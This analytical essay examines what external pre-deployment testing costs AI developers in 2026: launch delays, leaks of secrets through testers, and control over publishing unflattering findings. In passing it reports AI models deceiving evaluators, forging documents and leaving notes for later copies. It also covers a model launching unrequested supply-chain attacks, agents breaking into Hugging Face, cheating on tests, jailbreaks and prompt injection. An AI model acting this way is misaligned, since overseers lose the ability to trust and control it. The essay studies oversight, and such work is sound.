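Suppose a developer earns $500 million a week and the new model would raise this by 4% (both figures are invented). A one-week delay costs $20 million in sales, some of which the developer may recover if the model stays on the market a week longer. If customers who account for 0.1% of revenue also leave for a year, the developer loses another $26 million, for a total of $46 million. Estimating the loss as a seventh of seven weeks' total revenue would give $500 million, more than ten times as much.

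The second part of the sum depends heavily on what rivals are doing, while the developer's concern for safety doesn't affect the total. If rivals have nothing new and nobody leaves, the week costs $20 million. If a rival launches a strong model that week and five times as many customers leave as in the original estimate, it costs $150 million.

### The preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and released it to the public on 9 July. OpenAI said the US government had asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Quartz (2026) reported roughly 20 partners. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the best route to a broad release within weeks, but objected to making such limits permanent because they kept the best tools from users, including those who defend computer networks.

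Other accounts support the view that the government delayed the public launch. TechSpot (2026), relaying The Information, reported that Sam Altman had told staff the full release would be delayed, and that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office. According to Quartz, CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, and Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* reported that the Commerce Department then approved the wider release after further testing, though this detail comes from a single unnamed source.

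So the government's request very probably caused the staggered launch, but it is unclear whether it accounts for all 13 days or only some of them. OpenAI's announcements give no date on which it would otherwise have released the model to everyone. The company also used the preview to find and repair weaknesses in its safeguards, so it might have wanted part of that time anyway.

Timing also limited the harm to OpenAI at first, because Anthropic's competing model, Fable 5, was off the market for the first five days of the preview. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and for the next eight days Anthropic could sell its best general-purpose model to the public while OpenAI could not sell its own.

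### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days. The controls clearly interrupted sales, but they applied to a product already on the market, so the 18 days do not count as time lost to pre-deployment testing.

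According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit them. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding work. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. This looks like an ordinary round of repair and retesting, except that customers were waiting. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, so it isn't possible to say how much of the suspension went to repairs rather than negotiation.

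After the dispute, Anthropic promised the government more early access to its most capable models, with Anthropic staff working alongside the evaluators. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, read this as an attempt to avoid further delays, and noted that open hostility with the administration could obstruct Anthropic's plans to go public. A company in that position might accept two weeks of testing before a launch to avoid three weeks off the market afterward, regardless of its views on safety. But earlier testing does not guarantee that a company will avoid such an interruption, since Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-deployment tests for nearly two years when the order came.

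### Commitment or competition

The cost of a delay is the number of days multiplied by the cost of each day. Commitment can plausibly affect the number of days, as it did for A, which had fewer faults left to repair than B. A developer that wants a proper test can also send the model to testers early. Events in the summer of 2026 support this only weakly. Anthropic says it doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch and blocked far more borderline requests than in any earlier release. It still lost 18 days over a jailbreak it considered minor. It might have lost more without that preparation, but other people's decisions largely determined how long it waited.

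How much a developer loses from each day of delay depends mostly on competition. A committed developer with a rival about to launch may lose more from a week's delay than a careless one with little competition. Delay therefore seems to hurt mainly the developers under the most competitive pressure, and to a lesser extent the less committed ones, because they have left problems unfixed. A long delay is weak evidence of commitment by itself, since it can also result from giving testers the model too late. It would be stronger evidence if a developer gave testers the same four weeks when a rival was days from launching as when the market was quiet. Outsiders could check this if testers published the dates their access began and ended.

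## Leakage of secrets about unreleased models

A developer can't undo the leak of a secret to a rival, though it can sometimes make up for a lost week. External testers inevitably learn some secrets, starting with the existence of a new model.

### What testers learn and what rivals would gain

To arrange a test, the developer has to tell the tester that a model exists and when it needs the results, which roughly reveals the launch date. The tester then learns what the model can do by testing it. Some testers also read the model's raw chain of thought, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol, and may learn about training methods or architecture (the model's internal design) from questionnaires and interviews.

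| What the tester learns | What a rival could do with it | How long it stays valuable |
|---|---|---|
| A new model exists | Prepare for a launch | Until the developer announces the model |
| Release date | Launch first, or cut prices that week | Until the launch |
| Capabilities | Decide which of its own projects to speed up or drop | Mostly until the launch, when customers can measure them |
| Reasoning text | Train its own model to imitate it | Past the launch, if customers never see the raw text |
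| Training methods | Copy what works and skip failed experiments | Until rivals find the methods themselves |
| Architecture | Build a similar model | Until rivals find the design themselves |

Developers don't publish estimates of what these secrets are worth, so the table is based on inference from how the companies compete. The value of a leak also depends on how much output it exposes, because imitating a model takes a lot of it. A few leaked transcripts are therefore worth much less than a working password to the model.

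METR (2026) sorts the company data it holds into four categories. The most sensitive covers architectures, training processes, release dates and incidents inside a company. The next covers output from private models, hidden reasoning, and the passwords that give METR access to unreleased models or models without safeguards. METR doesn't mention weights in either category. Anyone who stole a model's weights could run it without the developer's help. If the NSA ran models on government computers, one of the options its deputy director described, the developer would presumably have to give it the weights.

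### How a secret could get out

Many leaks would not involve theft. In an account of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns staff about thin walls, calendar entries that appear on meeting-room displays, and bets on prediction markets about matters they may have inside knowledge of. Even saying "we don't have access to that model" can leak information, because a listener can work out by elimination which models METR does have access to.

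Testers can also take what they learned to a new employer. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the US AI Safety Institute before it became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. Her move is not evidence of a leak, but a tester who makes a similar move will remember what worked and what didn't at other companies. They could steer the new employer away from approaches that failed elsewhere without sharing a single confidential document. The duty of secrecy in OpenAI's published contract excerpts also ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

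A tester can carry knowledge between companies without changing jobs. METR, for example, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October 2026, a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, and another Anthropic review on 5 November. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees, could take proprietary information to rivals.

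Secrets can also leak through published reports, because a detail that seems harmless to a tester may show a specialist at a rival company how a model works. Developers guard against this by checking reports before publication, which also gives them a chance to remove criticism.

Government testing can involve more than one agency, as the joint American and British test of o1 did. Each extra agency adds people and computers that the developer did not choose. A government is less likely than a rival company to sell a competing chatbot, but foreign spies target government computers, and an agency such as the NSA may want to use what it learns for its own work.

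### Two attacks on METR

METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In the first, an attacker stole an API key in March, the password that lets software use a company's models. A METR researcher had been running AI agents on a rented cloud computer outside METR's own systems. The app that controlled them had a flaw that silently switched off its login check and left the machine open to the internet for several days. The attacker asked an agent for the key, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of model time over three weeks.

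METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of model time and produce odd errors. The developer had also provided the credits free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it and couldn't set a spending limit on the key. The key worked only for publicly available models, and the researcher had no access to confidential data, so the attacker got only what a paying customer could buy. A stolen key to an unreleased model could have given a rival weeks of output to copy.

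The second incident came closer to exposing confidential data. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up passwords. At the time, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could have let an outsider reach unpublished results. The site's database should have held only data on public models, but METR had put some sensitive model data in it by mistake. METR took the site offline after the tip, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it.

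The hackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, and it believes that nobody reached sensitive information in either incident. An outside security firm checked METR's findings on the stolen key, while METR's account of the May attack relies more on its own investigation. METR made minor wording changes to the published version after showing it to several AI companies.

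METR also shut off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it assessed the danger from the attack. A tester with only a week before a launch could lose much of its testing time to a similar interruption.

Neither incident is a confirmed leak of a developer's secrets through a tester. Such a leak could stay hidden, because a rival that benefited would have no reason to admit it, and the developer and the tester might both prefer to settle the matter privately.

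### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI said on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Some of the alleged violations involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

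The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dispute to a 1 September article in The Information, a technology news site. The article claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for the source.

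Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. METR had also contracted him to help investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

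OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

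The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They also deny being The Information's source, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026). They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, believe they were fired over how they communicated with evaluators, according to CNBC (2026).

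OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote on X that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says that she did so by mistake and reported it, and that she had asked the company to remove her access. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

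Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI has not said publicly what information leaked or who received it, and the researchers can't easily disprove an accusation without details. If OpenAI is right, the information leaked through a conversation between its own employees and an outsider, and better security on a tester's computers would not have prevented that.

The dismissals may make testing harder whichever side is right. Korbak and Balesni say former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations, and Balesni says some worry that OpenAI will search their phones. Testers learn little from interviews if employees are too nervous to speak. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes the three researchers' request that OpenAI state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Clear rules would help OpenAI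 too, since staff who know what they may say are less likely to reveal a secret by accident.

OpenAI has not ended such work. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system, possibly before the dismissals.

Developers also face leaks from people not involved in testing. In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, though according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the real reason was that he took security concerns to the board. If 600 employees already know a secret, telling six testers increases the number of people who could leak it by only 1%. The risk may rise by more than that if the testers also work with rivals or keep the information on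 less secure computers.

### What the defences cost the test

Confidentiality contracts let a developer take action after a leak, but they do little when nobody can prove who was responsible. They also keep useful knowledge from the public. METR tells its staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers, and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as saying that no company has a model close to managing a particular task. Such a remark could reveal what METR has seen, but it might also be information that a government needs.

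Developers can keep the model's weights on their own computers and let testers use it remotely, which also lets them cut off access immediately. But a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model to do well on them. OpenAI's option of keeping no record of what testers type reduces that problem, but makes it harder to detect someone using a key stolen from a tester.

Testers can also work on the developer's premises. Six METR employees have hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters. This keeps more confidential material off METR's computers, but the testers depend on equipment the developer controls. The companies have also discussed having their employees observe embedded teams at work. That would conflict with METR's proposal to interview staff privately, since staff may be less frank about a problem when a colleague is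 listening.

A secure computing environment lets testers run analyses but take out only approved results. Anthropic has used a comparable restriction to protect its users' privacy. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude without receiving the raw transcripts, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. When testers study an unreleased model this way, a summary could hide something important. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating, so a tester who could see only the final scores might have been badly misled.

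Limits on copying have a similar drawback. If transcripts must stay with the developer, a thief who breaks into the tester's systems won't find them there. But the tester can't go back to them months later if someone discovers a new kind of misbehaviour or the developer disputes a finding.

METR also limits what its own staff know. It checks the backgrounds of new hires and rehearses awkward questions with them. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its output. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so this restriction can leave few colleagues able to check a surprising result. Classified government testing limits access further, because participants need security clearance.

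The companies have also discussed a stricter rule that would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Testers would then lose much of their ability to compare developers. In March 2026, METR reported that it had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Months later it reported the similar test at OpenAI, and it found new weaknesses at both companies. Testers who have seen one company's mistakes know where to look at the next, but developers fear leaks because testers carry such knowledge between companies.

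### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

A sceptic could object that secrecy is a convenient excuse, since a developer can call any awkward fact a trade secret and the public can't check the claim without seeing the fact. The Hugging Face investigation gives this objection some support. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The gaps may have been accidental, but OpenAI was able to share more than it had at first.

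Developers did have real secrets to protect, however. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Both concerns were reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information on computing power and training as examples of safety-relevant material that is too commercially sensitive to publish. A rival could use it to estimate how much a model cost to build and to work out how to build a similar one.

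Architecture is the hardest case. Testers who look for deception often rely on a model's written reasoning. If a new design lets a model do more of its thinking without writing it down, testers need to know, because a transcript with no signs of deception is then weaker evidence of honesty. If the design also makes the model better, a rival would want to know about it too. The Information's disputed claims about Astra described a design that did both.

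Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from the METR team at its offices, because it considers the risk of a leak too high. Withholding only the architecture is easier to defend than withholding everything, but METR must then rely on Anthropic to say whether a design change has made the model's reasoning harder to follow. Anthropic could answer that question without explaining the design, and METR could partly check the answer by giving the model problems that are hard to solve without writing out the steps.

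The risk of leaks is weakest as an excuse when a developer refuses to show the material to any outsider. To review Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) read the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of the company's internal review, and interviewed key employees. Such arrangements show that a developer can share secrets with some testers and still keep them from its rivals.

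### Technical lead or commitment

The expected cost of a leak is the chance that it happens multiplied by what the developer would lose. In the earlier example, Developer A's expected loss of $60 million could come from a 2% chance of losing methods worth $3 billion. Developer B's expected loss was zero. If A and B swapped methods but kept their attitudes to safety, B would face the $60 million expected loss and A would face none, because the loss depends on a developer's technical lead.

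Commitment may raise the chance of a leak, because a committed developer may invite more testers and show them more. If that doubled the chance to 4%, A's expected loss would rise to $120 million. Access would then cost the committed developer more than an uncommitted one. To work as a costly signal, it would have to cost the committed developer less.

Observers should therefore be careful about praising openness. A company that plans to publish its model's weights gives up little by showing testers the architecture, and a company that is behind may have few methods worth stealing. A leading developer's refusal to share a valuable design also doesn't show that it is careless, since a committed developer would have the same commercial reason to refuse.

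How a developer protects its secrets can indicate whether it wants a thorough test. Withholding material from testers costs little but makes the test worse. Providing offices, secure equipment and employees' time costs more, but it lets testers see more without increasing the risk of a leak. A developer that only wanted publicity would have little reason to pay for this if outsiders gave it the same credit for a shallow test.

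## Unflattering findings and who controls their publication

A developer's right to check reports for secrets also affects how much a damaging finding harms the developer. The harm depends on who may publish the finding, how soon, and who may remove text before publication.

### Four routes to the public

Sometimes the developer summarizes the tester's findings, usually in a system card. Sometimes the tester writes a report but needs the developer's approval to publish it. Under looser terms, the tester decides what to publish and the developer can remove only confidential details. A government institute may also publish a report in its own name.

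OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows how a developer can present a bad finding when it writes the summary. CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An outsider who combined them with another kind of attack could take over a user's session in about half of attempts. OpenAI disclosed this as an example of "real-world security improvements" from working with governments. Readers learned of a serious fault, but OpenAI chose which findings to describe, and outsiders couldn't tell whether there were others.

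The difference between approval and redaction depends on what counts as confidential. In OpenAI's published contract excerpts, confidential information includes the tester's own findings, so a right to remove it could in principle cover a whole report.

Timing matters because customers can act on a warning most easily before they buy. In the month OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published its finding that the model cheated unusually often. AISI published its report on GPT-6 Astra 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

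In the earlier example, Developer A had a 10% chance of a finding that would cost it $50 million, and the less committed Developer B had a 40% chance. Suppose the loss occurs only if the finding reaches the public. With invented chances of publication, the expected costs are:

| Who controls publication | Chance that a damaging finding comes out | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
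| Developer writes the summary | 10% | $0.5m | $2m |
| Tester needs approval | 30% | $1.5m | $6m |
| Developer can only redact | 80% | $4m | $16m |
| Government publishes everything | 100% | $5m | $20m |

B's expected cost is $1.5 million higher than A's in the first row and $15 million higher in the last. Control over publication is also worth more to B, which saves $18 million by writing its own summary, while A saves $4.5 million.

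### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published at the model's launch in May 2025, included Apollo Research's advice not to release an earlier version of the model. Apollo had tested a snapshot from before the end of training to see whether it would deceive people when deception helped it achieve a goal. Apollo set the goal in an invented scenario and usually told the model to pursue it at any cost.

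The snapshot did so more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It sometimes kept up a deception under questioning, and in some runs it forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot to customers or inside the company.

Anthropic replied in the same document that it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed this mostly to a fault it had not yet fixed, which made the model too willing to obey harmful instructions. It also pointed out that real-world risk is hard to judge from such artificial scenarios, and said it was confident that the finished model did not have the fault to the same degree.

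Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Apollo's advice, since no law required it and many companies would have left it out. But the disclosure was also fairly easy to make, because Anthropic could report the fault and the repair together. The advice covered only the snapshot, so customers had to take Anthropic's word that the product was better. Publishing the same advice about the version it was about to sell would have been a harder test of Anthropic's candour.

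### GPT-6 Astra in simulated networks

AISI's report of 28 September 2026 concerned GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI had tested a pre-release version in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside Astra's assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

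The comparison was awkward for OpenAI because it suggested that its newer model was more likely to exceed its instructions. The figures don't quite establish that, since they count completed attacks, which depend on a model's skill as well as its inclination to attack. If both models had tried in 30% of runs but Sol had finished only about a fifth of its attempts, the results would look much the same. The tests were also run with the filters off, so they don't show how often a customer would see this behaviour. They are more relevant to how Astra might act with wide freedom and weak controls, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

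Astra stayed on the market after the report. Outsiders can't see the terms of the test, so they can't tell whether OpenAI could have delayed or changed AISI's text. But the report shows that a government institute can name a developer's product and publish an embarrassing finding about it, even when the institute depends on that developer for early access.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports that explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR has reviewed several of them under terms that changed during 2026.

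For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. The company had concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 contributing substantially to a catastrophe. METR agreed but found significant problems with the reasoning. For instance, Anthropic had tested the model's honesty in artificial situations, and METR thought the model might recognise these as tests and behave better than usual.

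METR also assessed the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, four as intellectual property and one for public safety. It found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic should also have cited operational security for the public safety passage. METR concluded that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside.

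This check covered only text that Anthropic had visibly removed. METR did not assess whether the report should have included other facts that METR had learned privately, although it published some of them itself. For example, Anthropic had told METR that its experiments on whether the model could carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably did worse than reported. This slightly reduced METR's concern about that ability but slightly increased its suspicion that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

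A more embarrassing correction concerned a staff survey. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees believed Opus 4.6 could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first given other answers, and Anthropic had then contacted them. METR disclosed in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) that one of the five never directly answered the question afterwards. The lowest probability employees could choose was also "less than 50%", so even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could still be serious.

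METR again agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, this time that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but called the report's evidence inadequate. METR based its agreement partly on other tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either review. It had the same power over a shorter one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied solely on the company's internal version of its August report on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe,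 but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

| Review in 2026 | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage | Redaction and veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about training |
| May, automated research | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| October, misalignment | Redaction and veto | No redactions; minor changes to wording and method |
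| November, automated research | Redaction of non-public information | METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions |

Judging from the record, Anthropic does not appear to have used its powers to suppress criticism of its reasoning. A veto would have been awkward in the March and May reviews because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, and people would have asked why if a review had not appeared. If a review had been secret, the public would not have known it was missing.

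Private discussion can still soften a review before any redaction. Anthropic revised its sabotage report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. Improving a report in response to criticism is good, but readers of the final review alone could have missed how much needed fixing. METR avoided this by listing the dropped criticisms in an appendix.

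METR has also disclosed redactions in its work with OpenAI. In an online discussion of METR's GPT-5 report, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed the removed material, which included some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of it affected METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was similarly open about its work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence to release, but METR gave none of them editorial control over the public version.

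### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. Two people told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. One person said Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October.

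Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, which is not a full denial. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information as standard practice and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Because anonymous sources described the private talks, it is hard to say how far either company had pressed its demands, but their own replies confirm that they kept some control.

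METR published its alternative on 14 October. According to Reuters, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that they let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on access. Without timely publication, a developer with no veto could still delay a report until nobody cared about the model. METR also wants to say whether its findings depend significantly on information that readers can't see, so that readers would know if a developer had cut an important passage.

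Anthropic announced the next day that it could not veto the findings of METR's new work inside the company. METR promised to describe the limits of that work openly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Apollo's terms for similar work at OpenAI bar redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI still controls much of what its assessors can examine.

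A tester that hopes for another invitation is under pressure even with a better contract. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack. The two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They stood by their findings and told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged, as Reuters reported, that fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation as well as control over findings.

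### What governments publish and withhold

CAISI needed no permission to test models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, because anyone could download them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in autumn 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted to divert them from their tasks.

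DeepSeek could not remove these results or delay them until after a launch. But a tester that doesn't need the developer's consent may have interests of its own. The Trump administration had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used this one to announce that "American AI dominates". NIST's announcement identified DeepSeek's failures by name but reported the American models' results on these two tests as a group. The political framing suggests that unflattering results about American companies might have been harder to publish, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

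An earlier study gives that suspicion some support. In October 2024, about 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including one from Meta, and found 139 new ways around their safeguards. NIST and the company Humane Intelligence ran the exercise. People told WIRED that government officials withheld the completed report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

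In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, ordered CAISI to stop publishing while the administration carried out the president's new executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally, according to Hindustan Times. Congress began asking about the halt in August, and AP found in November that the centre was still not publishing.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at the work. But OpenAI had praised CAISI's discoveries a year earlier, so CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that stayed secret. In either case, a developer that gives CAISI access now runs less risk of public embarrassment than the last row of the table implies. Giving CAISI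 access is therefore weaker evidence of commitment, however thorough its private testing may be.

### What a bad finding costs

No published study appears to have measured the customers, investment or trust an AI developer loses because of an external tester's unflattering finding. The $50 million in the example is an assumption, and the real figure could be close to zero for most findings.

The effect of a finding is hard to separate from other influences. Apollo's advice about Opus 4 came out with a new product, and the launch was attracting customers at the same time, so any that the advice put off would have been hard to spot. A drop in sales after AISI's report on Astra could equally have come from a competitor's new model. Anthropic has filed the papers needed to go public, and if it does, investors' reactions may become easier to study. Researchers could then compare the change in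 its share price with the wider market's on the day a critical report appears, provided investors hadn't already heard the news.

There is some indirect evidence that unflattering findings hurt AI developers. Mother Jones described approval of OpenAI's technology as plummeting after months of security failures, but those were real incidents, which probably alarm people more than simulated ones. The companies' efforts to control publication suggest that they expect criticism to hurt, though they would ask for similar powers if they feared leaks.

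The clearest commercial loss, the suspension of Fable 5, came from the government's reaction to a finding. A finding that worries one official may therefore be a greater risk to a developer than one that worries many customers.

Unflattering findings don't all hurt a developer equally, and some alarming ones may even help sales. A company that wants to find weaknesses in its own network could read a report of strong hacking ability as a recommendation. Evidence that a model ignores instructions is less likely to attract customers, because this behavior would also cause problems for those with harmless aims.

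### Publishing one's own failures

A developer might answer that disclosing bad results gains more trust than it loses. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026 is a serious test of this argument because it revealed failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. The Russian technology site iXBT described them in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). For 11 months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on platforms where contractors rated the company's models. About 50,000 contractors held 133 million conversations there.

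An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the usual records, so Anthropic had to search the raw transcripts after finding the problem in April. It used another of its models to flag 1,197 suspicious conversations, 757 of them from its own teams, and found no clear malicious use. It also admitted that the discovery made it more likely that other undetected problems existed.

Amodei has cited Anthropic's extensive reports among the things it has done to its own disadvantage. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the actions Amodei listed hurt the company, but thinks other considerations forced it to act in several cases. A careless competitor could also publish reports that admit small faults, but it would be less willing to admit to an 11-month failure of a safeguard against biological weapons, so a disclosure like that is better evidence of candour.

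It is also evidence of the failure itself. Anthropic's February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk, and the company published the August account about four months after discovering the problem. It had also had its Mythos 5 model review the report using internal documents. The review described the report as mostly candid but criticized it for omitting the most informative incident. Anthropic called the criticism fair and published it. That was unusually open, but readers still did not learn what the incident was, and a developer's own model is no replacement for an external tester with the right to publish.

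No one has measured whether developers gain more trust than they lose from such disclosures. A net gain is more plausible among specialist readers, who can distinguish a voluntary admission from a scandal, than among customers who see only a headline. Disclosure can also make a developer seem more honest but less competent, and a bank choosing a supplier may care more about competence.

### Carelessness, ability and reputation

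A careful developer should have fewer faults for testers to find, so its expected cost from unflattering findings should be lower. But findings also depend on the model's abilities and how hard the tests are. If accepting harder tests raised developer A's chance of a damaging finding from 10% to 40%, its expected cost would equal developer B's.

The publication terms a developer accepts are better evidence of its commitment than the number of bad findings, because a less committed developer has more to gain from controlling publication. The terms are the strongest evidence when the developer accepts them before seeing the results, since it can't know what it will have to let the tester publish. A request for a narrow right to redact secrets is weak evidence against commitment, because the developer may be protecting valuable methods. A request for a veto is harder to explain that way, since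 redaction would protect the same secrets.

A damaging finding can hurt a developer more if it promotes its safety record. Suppose such a finding would cost A $100 million, because customers chose it for its caution, and B only $25 million, because nobody expected much of it. With the original chances of 10% and 40%, each would face an expected cost of $10 million. The expected cost would no longer be higher for B, the less committed developer, so A would have as much reason as B to want control over what testers publish.

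## Legal exposure from documented findings

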